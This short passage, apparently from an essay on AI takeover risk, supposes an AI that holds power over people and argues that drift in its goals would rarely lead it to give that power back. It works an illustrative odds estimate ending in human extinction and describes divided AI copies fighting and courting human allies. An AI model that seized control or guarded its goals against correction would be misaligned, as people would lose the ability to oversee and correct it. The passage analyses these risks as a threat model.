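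An AI whose goals became kinder would not necessarily give up control. Most new goals would be easier to achieve with power, and the AI would defend them as firmly as it defended the old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each significant change in its goals has a 1% chance of leading it to hand power back and a 5% chance of leading it to wipe people out. The chance that people go extinct before they regain power would then be five in six.

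Uneven drift might give people a better chance. If some copies of the AI changed and others did not, they might fight, and either side might want human allies. People would have the most to offer in the first years, while the AI still needed their work. The AI would also be upgrading itself fastest in those years and would have the least time to check each new version.
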